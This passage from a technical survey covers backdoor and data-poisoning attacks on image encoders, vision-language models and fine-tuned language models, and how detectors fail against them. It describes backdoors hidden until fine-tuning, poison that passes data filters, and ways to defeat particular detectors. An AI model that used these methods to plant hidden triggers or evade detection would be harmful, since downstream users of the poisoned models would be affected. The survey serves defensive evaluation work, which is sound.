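The first bracket compares the two encoders under the same readout, and the second measures the effect of fine-tuning on MAE. The experiment gives only their sum, 27.4 points. If fine-tuning removed 15 points from MAE, as it did from SimCLR with the stronger CTRL trigger, MAE would have scored about 17% with a linear classifier, the same as MSF, one of the view-matching methods. If fine-tuning removed nothing, the whole gap would be a difference between the encoders, though their different networks and training lengths could still explain part of it.

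Fine-tuning both models would make the comparison fairer, but a low success rate for MAE could then mean either that pretraining never created the backdoor or that fine-tuning erased it more easily than in BYOL. Verma and colleagues' results show that the second is realistic. Using a linear classifier for both is also a problem, because MAE does badly with one when labels are scarce. Separating these effects requires testing each encoder with both fine-tuning and a linear classifier. Shen and colleagues tested one of the missing combinations, MAE with a linear classifier, and got a weak single-patch result.

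### When the new task has no target class

An encoder poisoned to confuse triggered images with trucks may later be used to classify flowers. The usual success rate is then meaningless, because the classifier has no truck class. Li and colleagues instead measured how much the CTRL attack reduced accuracy. They pretrained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on top of it. Accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones.

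A loss of 35 points is serious, but it doesn't show that the attacker still controls the result. Suppose the trigger sends a share $q$ of the pictures to one of the ten classes, and the classifier treats the rest as before. A tenth of the redirected pictures really belong to that class, so

$$0.1\,q+0.557\,(1-q)=0.205$$

and $q$ is about 0.77. Scattering the same 77% at random over the ten classes would give exactly the same accuracy. Both figures also come from the poisoned encoder. A clean encoder might lose accuracy on triggered pictures too, because the pattern disturbs them, and the poison is responsible only for the loss beyond that.

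The attacker seems to keep some control over the mistakes. When the target in pretraining was "truck" and the new task had no such class, the new classifier tended to assign triggered pictures to similar classes, such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train". The encoder had apparently placed these pictures near trucks, and the classifier used the nearest labels it had. An attacker would find it much harder to predict the labels in a task without vehicles.

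### Encoders that the attacker has altered

An attacker who controls the released encoder, with or without control of the data, has more options. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a finished encoder and train it further. One part of their loss moves the vectors of triggered images towards those of target-class images, and another keeps the vectors of clean images as they were. A second network learns to make a trigger that is hard to see. The victim then trains only a classifier.

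With encoders pretrained by SimCLR, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time on average across six combinations of pretraining and downstream data. The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* adds MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL and SwAV, which sorts views into clusters and predicts one view's cluster from another. In those tests, the average success rate was 99.6% and the lowest was 96.9%. The success rate hardly depended on how useful the encoder was. One encoder pretrained with SimSiam led to only 29.0% accuracy on traffic signs, but the trigger worked 99.9% of the time.

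These results don't show that the five methods are equally vulnerable to poisoned data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that data poisoning has a different threat model. When they used CIFAR-10 for both pretraining and testing, their success rates on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam were all 99.99% or higher. CTRL relies on each method's own training, and its success rates on the same three ranged from 61.9% to 85.3%. Tampering removes the differences between methods because the attacker replaces the pretraining loss with their own.

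Pretraining may still affect which triggers are easy to plant. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an encoder gives all augmented copies of a picture the same vector, a trigger that is one of the augmentations can't act as a backdoor. The proof assumes that the encoder keeps this property, and an attacker who can change the weights may weaken it. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues used the *BadEncoder* method to plant a slight warping of the picture as a trigger, the attack succeeded only 10.9% of the time on average. They attribute this to the trigger's resemblance to the changes that SimCLR trains an encoder to ignore.

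### A backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide for an attacker who controls the released encoder but not the victim's data or training. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the encoder to imitate the victim, and searches for a trigger that works on all of them. He then uses labelled pictures to teach the encoder both the victim's likely task and the backdoor. Finally, he trains the encoder until the trigger stops working, and publishes it.

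With a ResNet-50 and aerial photographs in 45 classes, the trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time after the second step and 0.01% after the third, so a test of the published encoder with the attacker's own trigger would have found almost nothing. After the victim fine-tuned the whole encoder on clean pictures, the trigger succeeded 87.1% of the time. The success rate of an older attack, which relies on the victim freezing some layers, fell from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tuned all layers.

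The researchers found that the better the encoder had learned the real task in the second step, the more of the backdoor tended to return later (a correlation of 0.54). They suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the real task, which makes it harder for clean training to overwrite. This is what one would expect from the example with the banana feature. However, learning the task isn't enough for the backdoor to return. With one of the older attacks, the encoder also reached 68% accuracy on the task, but the trigger succeeded only 12.3% of the time after fine-tuning.

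Jin and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, which counts only images from other classes that the model did not already assign to the target class. On tissue slides with two classes, "tumour" and "no tumour", an older attack scored 57.0% on the usual measure and 1.9% on the strict one. Most of its apparent success came from slides that the model already classified as "no tumour". On aerial photographs from a second dataset, Poison-then-Hide had strict success rates of 87.5% with ResNet-50, 48.9% with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2.

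These rates do not support a ranking of pretraining objectives. The ResNet-50 was trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, and the CLIP encoder had already been fine-tuned on them. The attack also plants the backdoor with a supervised loss in all three cases. The figures for CLIP and DINOv2 are too uncertain to separate, with margins of 17 and 9 points respectively.

The attack depends on the attacker correctly guessing the victim's task. When the attacker and the victim both used photographs of house numbers, the strict success rate was 45.2%. It fell to 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, even though the ten classes were the same. The attack still worked in the one run that used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that updates a small set of added weights. The trigger succeeded 55.0% of the time, although the victim updated only 2.5% of the parameters.

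*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studies robot models that turn pictures and instructions into actions. The attacker again controls the model, and plants the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes least. After clean fine-tuning, the trigger worked 95.3% of the time on a set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack. It worked 79.8% of the time on real robots.

### Encoders inside vision-language models

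Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting an existing image encoder to a language model and training everything except the encoder. *BackdoorVLM* describes freezing the encoder in this way as common practice. The encoder's weights, and any backdoor in them, then reach the finished model unchanged.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, assume that the attacker controls the encoder. They used 5,000 pictures to alter a CLIP encoder and EVA, which they chose to represent masked-image training. Adding a faint pattern to any picture then made the encoder's output resemble its output for a picture chosen by the attacker, such as a cat on a carpet. With the altered CLIP encoder, the language model LLaVA-1.5 described the attacker's picture in 100% of triggered cases. With the altered EVA, MiniGPT-4 did so in 98% to 99%.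 Equally faint patterns optimised against the original encoders succeeded 25% of the time on average with CLIP and 2% with EVA, so the tampering caused most of the effect.

The altered CLIP encoder worked just as well in a larger version of LLaVA without further changes by the attacker. This is persistence, since both versions contain the same encoder. The older *BadEncoder* attack succeeded about 2% of the time with CLIP and at least 99% with EVA. Liu and Zhang suggest that the CLIP encoder was too small to learn that backdoor while keeping its normal abilities. Their own attack worked about equally well on both encoders, so the difference is better evidence about *BadEncoder* than about contrastive and masked training.

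Poisoned pretraining data might have a weaker effect on a vision-language model, which reads the encoder's detailed internal features, not just the short vector that CLIP compares with captions. Liu and Zhang tried two data-poisoning attacks on CLIP, including Carlini and Terzis's, and found that they raised the similarity between triggered pictures and a chosen picture by at most about 0.03. They conclude that caption poisoning can't control the features precisely enough. But an attacker who poisons captions about bananas only needs the language model to mention a banana, not describe a particular photograph, and this experiment doesn't test that.

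A vision-language model can be backdoored even when its image encoder is clean. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls only some of the fine-tuning data, and they keep LLaVA's image encoder frozen and clean. They paste a small picture into the corner of each poisoned image and replace the caption with a description of that picture. The model learns to describe the small picture and ignore the rest of the image, so after training the attacker can choose a new false description by pasting in a different picture. The encoder only has to recognise the small picture, which it learned to do in pretraining.

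## What a security and reliability evaluation should examine

People who use a pretrained encoder or a web dataset usually can't trace the source of every image, so they depend on detectors to find poison. Researchers designed most backdoor detectors for supervised classifiers, so an evaluator should check whether a defence transfers between objectives before relying on it to approve a model.

### Supervised detectors on view-matching models

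In supervised training, every poisoned picture comes with the label the classifier is trained to predict. The classifier can therefore learn that a patch means "Rottweiler" without placing patched pictures near real Rottweilers, as long as both end up in the same class. Detectors look for the traces this leaves, such as pictures whose loss falls unusually fast or a class whose pictures form two separate groups. View-matching backdoors put triggered pictures among those of the target class, and the encoder learns the trigger and the look of a Rottweiler from the same pictures at about the same pace, so both traces mostly disappear.

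*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* measures this overlap. The researchers pooled 800 pictures from each class with 800 poisoned ones, then found the pool's nearest neighbours to 1,000 other clean pictures of the target class. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned pictures, roughly the same share as came from the target class. In supervised models, poisoned pictures were no more common among the neighbours than pictures of any unrelated class.

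Anti-Backdoor Learning, a supervised defence, isolates the training pictures with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, isolating 1% of the pictures caught 92.8% of the poison in a supervised model but only 2.4% under view matching. The loss is still somewhat informative under view matching, because isolating 10% of the pictures caught 56.0% of the poison, while a random choice would have caught 10%. But this would also remove about 17 clean pictures for every poisoned one.

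Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean images, on the assumption that a backdoor uses separate neurons. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the backdoor from a supervised model. In a model trained by view matching, pruning reduced the attack's success and the accuracy on clean images together, so the backdoor disappeared only after almost all the neurons were removed.

Some detection failures depend on the trigger as well as the objective. SCAn, a statistical test for classes that mix two groups, found 28.0% of pictures with a frequency trigger under SimCLR and 68.0% in a supervised model, at a 2% false alarm rate. The figures were much closer for a patch trigger, at 76.7% and 85.5%. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every picture to a given class, and reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small pattern, indicated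 by a score above 2. The score was 4.57 for a patch in a supervised model and 1.09 for a patch under SimCLR. But Neural Cleanse also missed the frequency trigger in the supervised model, with a score of 1.47, so view matching can't be the only reason it misses frequency triggers.

### The same detectors on masked models

Shen and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on MAE with their nine-patch backdoor. It scored 1.57 on CIFAR-10 and 1.97 on STL-10, missing the backdoor both times because the scores were below the threshold of 2, though a repeated run on STL-10 might detect it. They also tested STRIP, which blends other pictures into an input and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant. STRIP missed 11.0% of the triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 94.1% on STL-10, with fewer than 5% false alarms on each. The attack succeeded almost every time on both datasets, so results from a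 single downstream task are weak evidence of how well a detector works.

Their third detector, spectral signatures, examines the training data. It finds the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most and scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$s_i=\big((f(x_i)-\bar f)^\top v\big)^2$$

Poisoned images scored 7.51 on average and clean ones 4.31, which Shen and colleagues count as a success. However, the poison made up 4.5% of the data, and its influence on the main direction grows with its share. When they poisoned the labelled data for a CIFAR-10 classifier built on MAE, the poisoned images scored higher than clean ones at a 50% share but lower at 1%. The result on pretraining data may therefore not hold when the share of poison is smaller.

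Poison may have been easier to find in masked models than in view-matching ones because the triggers differed. The nine coloured squares used with masked models are much cruder than the faint frequency pattern used with view-matching ones. Nobody appears to have run the same detectors on both families with the same poisoned files.

### Dense clusters and sparse neighbourhoods

Poisoning shows up differently in view-matching models. In a SimCLR encoder, triggered pictures lay much closer together than the pictures of any clean class. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* used this to clean CIFAR-10 by grouping the training pictures by representation, deleting the densest groups and training again. The table shows the results for two amounts of poison and two minimum group sizes, with the number of poisoned pictures left calculated from the detection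 rate.

| Poisoned pictures | Minimum group size | Poison caught | Poisoned pictures left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 96.6% | 17 | 13.3% |
| 500 | 100 | 80.1% | 100 | 43.8% |
| 2,500 | 30 | 98.8% | 30 | 19.9% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 97.8% | 55 | 59.8% |

Filtering that caught 97.8% of the poison left three times as many poisoned pictures as in a case where it caught 96.6%, which had less poison to begin with, and the backdoor still worked most of the time. An evaluator should report how much poison a filter leaves behind, then retrain on the filtered data to see whether that is enough to create a backdoor. Results also depend heavily on the filter's settings, and there is no obvious way to choose them without knowing how much poison there is. A slower grouping method caught 99.6% of the 500 poisoned pictures without a false alarm, but took an hour and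 a half instead of ten seconds.

In CLIP, poison shows up in the opposite way. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned pictures have unusually sparse neighbourhoods. They drew random samples of 2,048 pairs and scored each picture $q$ by comparing the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour with the same distance for its neighbours:

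$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

A score well above 1 marks an outlier. They used $k=16$.

Dense clusters under SimCLR and sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP may reflect the amount of poison more than the pretraining objective. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 2,048 pictures contains 0.2 poisoned ones on average, so a triggered picture's nearest neighbours are distant clean pictures. At 1%, the usual rate in view-matching experiments, the sample would contain about 20 poisoned pictures. These could fill all 16 nearest-neighbour places and make the same cluster look dense. Huang, Erfani and colleagues report that their detectors still work with up to 10% poison, so this reversal isn't inevitable, and a larger $k$ would mean that more poison was needed to cause it.

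With a convolutional image encoder, this score separated poisoned from clean pictures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 for all ten attacks. With a vision transformer, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. It was lowest for the attack that used truthful captions, though that attack succeeded only 19.0% of the time.

Cognitive Distillation, a detector from supervised learning, failed in a more worrying way. It looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the model's output. For a patch trigger, its AUROC was 0.97 with the convolutional encoder but 0.08 with the transformer, where it usually ranked clean pictures as more suspicious than poisoned ones. A user who deleted the most suspicious pictures would therefore have kept most of the poison. The transformer's data also contained ten times as much poison, so the network may not be the only cause of the difference.

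### What each defence needs

A detector that works well is still useless to someone without the access it requires. To filter CLIP's data, Huang, Erfani and colleagues first trained a model on the suspect pairs, which took about 100 hours of computing on A100 graphics cards. Scoring the pairs took another 15 minutes on four cards. They then deleted the most suspicious 10% and trained again.

A developer who controls training can step in earlier. In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues look for dense groups during view-matching training. They keep as suspects the pictures that lie far from ten clean reference pictures of every class, then add similar pictures. They train the encoder to push the suspects apart and continue training on the remaining data. Pushing the suspects apart is essential, since without that step CTRL still succeeded 86.4% of the time with SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

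With the full defence, the attack's success rate was 2.0%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a weak remnant of the backdoor, but on CIFAR-10 a clean encoder assigns about 10% of triggered pictures to the target class if the count includes pictures that belong there. Either they excluded those pictures, or the repaired encoder now assigns pictures to other classes even when they belong to the target class. A baseline from a clean encoder would settle this. The defence also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 3 to 4 points. Zhu and colleagues leave objectives other than contrastive learning to future work.

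*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that needs no clean data. The method hides different parts of each picture and looks for a region whose removal changes the picture's group. If pasting that region onto other pictures changes their groups too, it is probably a trigger. Of the 100 most suspicious regions in poisoned ImageNet-100, 96% contained the real trigger, compared with 3% for an earlier method. About half of the pictures it then deleted were clean. Because the method searches for a small region, it would probably miss a pattern that covers the whole picture.

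Many users neither have the training data nor control the training. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only the encoder and the image to be checked, whereas comparing encoders also requires trusted references. The method masks more and more of the image and tracks how its representation changes. A clean image's representation changes gradually, while that of an image with a trigger hardly changes until the trigger stops working, then jumps.

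The method raises many false alarms. With a backdoored CLIP transformer, it caught 95.8% of triggered pictures but also flagged 25.8% of clean ones. In the test, one picture in 20 had a trigger, so about 16% of the alarms were correct. If one picture in 10,000 had a trigger, there would be about 2,700 false alarms for every correct one. All the tests used encoders that an attacker had altered, so they don't show whether a backdoor learned from poisoned pretraining data would produce the same jump.

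| Defence | Tested on | What the user needs | Attack success without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Erfani and colleagues | CLIP | Training data, two training runs | 67–100%, then 0–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL on CIFAR-10 | Control of training, ten clean pictures per class | 98–99%, then 2–3% |
| Qian and colleagues | Patch triggers on ImageNet-100 | Training data, two training runs | 38.8%, then 0.7% |
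| *BackdoorIDS* | Altered SimCLR and CLIP encoders, including one inside LLaVA | The encoder and the picture | 83–100%, then 3–8% |

Users with clean data can try to repair an encoder. Saha and colleagues trained a new encoder to imitate a poisoned one on clean pictures only. The new encoder is never trained on pictures containing the trigger, so it has little opportunity to learn how the old one responded to it. But Qian and colleagues point out that this takes a substantial amount of trusted data. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) fine-tune CLIP on clean image-text pairs chosen to cover the affected classes. They used 100,000 pairs for a model pretrained on 3 million and 250,000 for one pretrained on 400 million. A separate image-segmentation model helped them find the trigger in 87% to 90% of backdoored samples. Bansal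 and colleagues' cleaning method failed on CLIP models whose pretraining included a self-supervised loss, so an evaluator should also test Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues' repair on such models.

### Poison that passes the filters

These data filters all look for something that sets poisoned examples apart, which an attacker can try to remove. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, instructed a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers look harmless. One, for example, converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models fine-tuned on them still came to favour the target.

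The effect survived all 11 filters and other data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried, except in a few individual combinations. When the target was Catholicism, GPT-4.1 named it as its favourite 64% of the time after a random tenth of the data was removed, 66% after filtering by a model told exactly how the attack worked, and 44% after another model rewrote every answer.

In the main experiments, every answer in the dataset came from the attacker's model. A filter that removes 5% of such a dataset leaves the rest just as poisoned, so the failure of rewriting is stronger evidence than the failure of filtering. The attack also survived both filtering and rewriting in a version with a trigger, where only half the data was poison. In both versions, the attacker controls far more of the data than someone who plants a few hundred web pages. The experiments show that data can pass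 a well-informed filter and still be harmful, but they concern fine-tuning, so they don't show that pretraining poison can hide equally well.

An evaluator should test the finished model as well as the data. When Draganov and colleagues questioned poisoned models directly, a judging model flagged something odd in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the planted preference depended on a trigger.

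### A protocol for comparing objectives

To measure same-data transfer, the evaluator should poison one dataset and train a model on it with each objective, keeping the network and readout the same. Otherwise, differences in network or readout will confound the results, as they did in earlier comparisons such as BYOL against MAE. If CLIP is included, the images need captions, which the image-only objectives ignore. The captions should be accurate so that the poison is the same for every objective.

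Augmentations are hard to hold constant across objectives, because SimCLR and MAE need different ones. Each objective should be trained once with its usual augmentations and once without any that are likely to destroy the trigger, such as blur when the trigger is a frequency pattern. The evaluator should also save encoders at several points in training. Some attacks peak early and fade, so a single test at the end could make whichever objective trained longest look more robust.

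The evaluator should also redesign the attack for each pretraining objective to find out what an attacker who knows the objective could do. For example, the attack could use false captions for CLIP, composite pictures for SimCLR and repeated triggers for MAE. Every redesign should get the same number of trial runs. If SimCLR gets ten attempts and MAE gets one, MAE will probably look safer than it is. I-JEPA has no published poisoning attack to adapt, so a failed attack on it is weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on the others.

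An evaluation should also compare each poisoned encoder with a clean one, trained on the same images without triggers and tested with the same trigger at the same strength. Without this baseline, a tester can mistake the effect of the trigger alone for that of the poison, as may have happened with BLTO. Defended models need the baseline too, as the 2.0% for DIFT shows.

The evaluator should vary the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the data. A first test needs only three datasets, with $n$ poisoned examples among $D$, $n$ among $2D$, and $2n$ among $2D$. The number matters if the attack stays equally strong when the dataset doubles, and the share matters if the attack weakens but recovers once the poison doubles too. Results differ even among language models. The number mattered most for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but in Draganov and colleagues' experiments,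 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

An evaluation needs several target classes because attack success can vary more between classes than between pretraining objectives. Using the same patch attack with 0.5% of the data poisoned, Qian and colleagues measured success rates of 9.3% for pickup trucks and 63.9% for Rottweilers. Success also varies with the trigger pattern, as it did for Shen and colleagues' coloured squares on MAE. Repeating some runs with a new random seed shows how much of a measured difference is due to chance.

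An evaluation should test each encoder with a linear classifier and with full fine-tuning, plus zero-shot matching if it is paired with a text encoder, because a backdoor may appear in only one of these tests. The tests take little compute compared with pretraining.

Finally, a tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An attacker who expects a search for one dense cluster could use many triggers, each on only a few pictures. Even three triggers aimed at different classes reduced the detection AUROC that Huang, Erfani and colleagues got with a transformer to 0.86, from 0.96 for a single patch. Someone who controls an encoder could train it so that the representation of a triggered picture changes gradually as more of the picture is covered, which might defeat *BackdoorIDS*. The tester should also fix every setting in advance, because a user with no known triggers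 can't check which value suits a new encoder. *BackdoorIDS*, for example, uses a scaling factor of 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP.

### Accidental triggers and ordinary damage

Training data can contain triggers that nobody planted. When Huang, Erfani and colleagues inspected the most isolated pictures in the original Conceptual Captions, they found notices that an image was no longer available, still paired with the missing pictures' captions. They also found similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times and made up about 0.03% of the data, three times the share poisoned in Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor experiment.

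They then searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any picture to that caption. When they pasted the pattern onto ImageNet pictures, it worked 92.4% of the time on their own model and 98.9% of the time on a public model trained on a larger dataset. This suggests that both models had learned an accidental backdoor. However, optimised patches can also fool encoders that have no backdoor, as Zhou and colleagues' patches did. A fair check would be to run the same search for ordinary captions and compare the size and success of the patterns it finds.

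Image-only training has a similar problem with watermarks. If most of the wedding cakes in a dataset come from one picture agency, the agency's logo could act like Saha and colleagues' patch. By the same analogy, MAE might ignore one small logo but learn a watermark that repeats across the whole picture. The evaluator can look for recurring patterns in the data, paste them onto unrelated pictures, and compare their effect with an unfamiliar pattern's effect at the same size.

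The evaluation should also test pictures damaged by blur, noise, compression and poor lighting, which occur without an attacker. These tests can use the clean encoders trained as baselines, so they need no extra pretraining. They should cover more than one kind of damage, because Mansur and colleagues' JEPA encoders responded in opposite ways to noise and to changes in brightness. The evaluator should also record which wrong classes the damaged pictures are assigned to, because a fall in accuracy alone would not reveal a one-sided error, such as the tendency of Shen and colleagues' clean MAE to label patched pictures as aeroplanes.

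Ordinary loss of image quality can also disable a detector. Huang, Li and colleagues found that their method could no longer recognise triggers in a backdoored CLIP transformer when they compressed images heavily, with a JPEG quality setting below 40.

### A test matrix and its cost

Suppose that an evaluator compares CLIP, SimCLR, MAE and I-JEPA on the 2.3 million captioned pictures that Huang, Erfani and colleagues could still download from Conceptual Captions. Each objective faces four poisons. A patch, a frequency pattern and a composite picture are the same for all four objectives, and the fourth poison is a redesign for that objective alone. With three target classes, two budgets (1,000 and 10,000 pictures, or about 0.04% and 0.4% of the data) and three random seeds, the number of poisoned training runs is

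$$4\times4\times3\times2\times3=288$$

Training clean encoders for four objectives with three seeds each adds 12 runs, for a total of 300. If every run took 100 hours on an A100, as training CLIP did for Huang, Erfani and colleagues, all 300 would take 30,000 A100-hours, not counting trial runs for the redesigned attacks.

The evaluator can avoid most of this work by putting three backdoors in each dataset, each with its own trigger and target class. Huang, Erfani and colleagues did this with a convolutional CLIP, and the triggers still succeeded 74.7% of the time. Two such datasets cover six target classes. With the larger budget and one seed, the first round takes $4\times4\times2=32$ runs.

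Only the combinations of objective and poison that clearly exceed the baseline then need a closer look. If 8 of the 16 do, testing the smaller budget on both datasets takes 16 runs, and two more seeds on one dataset take another 16. Backdoors in the same model might weaken one another, so four runs with a single backdoor serve as a check. With the 12 clean encoders, this comes to

$$32+16+16+4+12=80$$

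or about 8,000 hours. It also covers twice as many target classes as the full matrix.

Saving this time weakens the negative results, which developers will be most eager to cite. Suppose a poison fails for all six target classes. If the true chance of success for a randomly chosen class and trigger were $p$, the chance of six failures would be $(1-p)^6$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.39. Six failures are therefore compatible with an attack that works for more than a third of classes. Bringing the upper limit on $p$ below 10% would take 29 failures in a row, and more if backdoors in the same model tend to fail together. Before calling an objective resistant, the evaluator should use some of the saved time to test more target classes.

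Using a smaller network would take even less compute, but it could give false reassurance, since Carlini and Terzis's smallest CLIP models never acquired the backdoor.

### Official guidance and existing benchmarks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-2 E2025, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by when they occur in a model's life cycle, and it distinguishes availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. It gives evaluators a common vocabulary and an overview of defences, but it isn't a test procedure and doesn't explain how to measure whether one poisoned dataset harms models trained with different objectives. It also treats predictive and generative AI separately, although the same pretrained encoder may end up in both an X-ray classifier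 and a chatbot that describes pictures.

Other guidance puts more weight on checking the data. Draganov and colleagues cite OWASP, a software-security foundation, when discussing the impression that such checks can prevent poisoning. Their own results contradict that impression for at least one kind of attack.

Each existing benchmark covers part of the protocol. Dai and colleagues' comparison includes only view-matching objectives, and *BackdoorVLM* poisons only fine-tuning data. BackdoorLLM, from which Draganov and colleagues took one of their test datasets, covers language models. ImageNet-C covers ordinary image damage, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, but has no triggers.

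No benchmark appears to train view-matching, masked and image–text models both on the same poisoned files and with an attack redesigned for each. Few laboratories could afford to do even the 80 runs again for every new defence. If one published its poisoned and clean encoders along with the data, others could test new detectors and readouts on them without repeating the pretraining.
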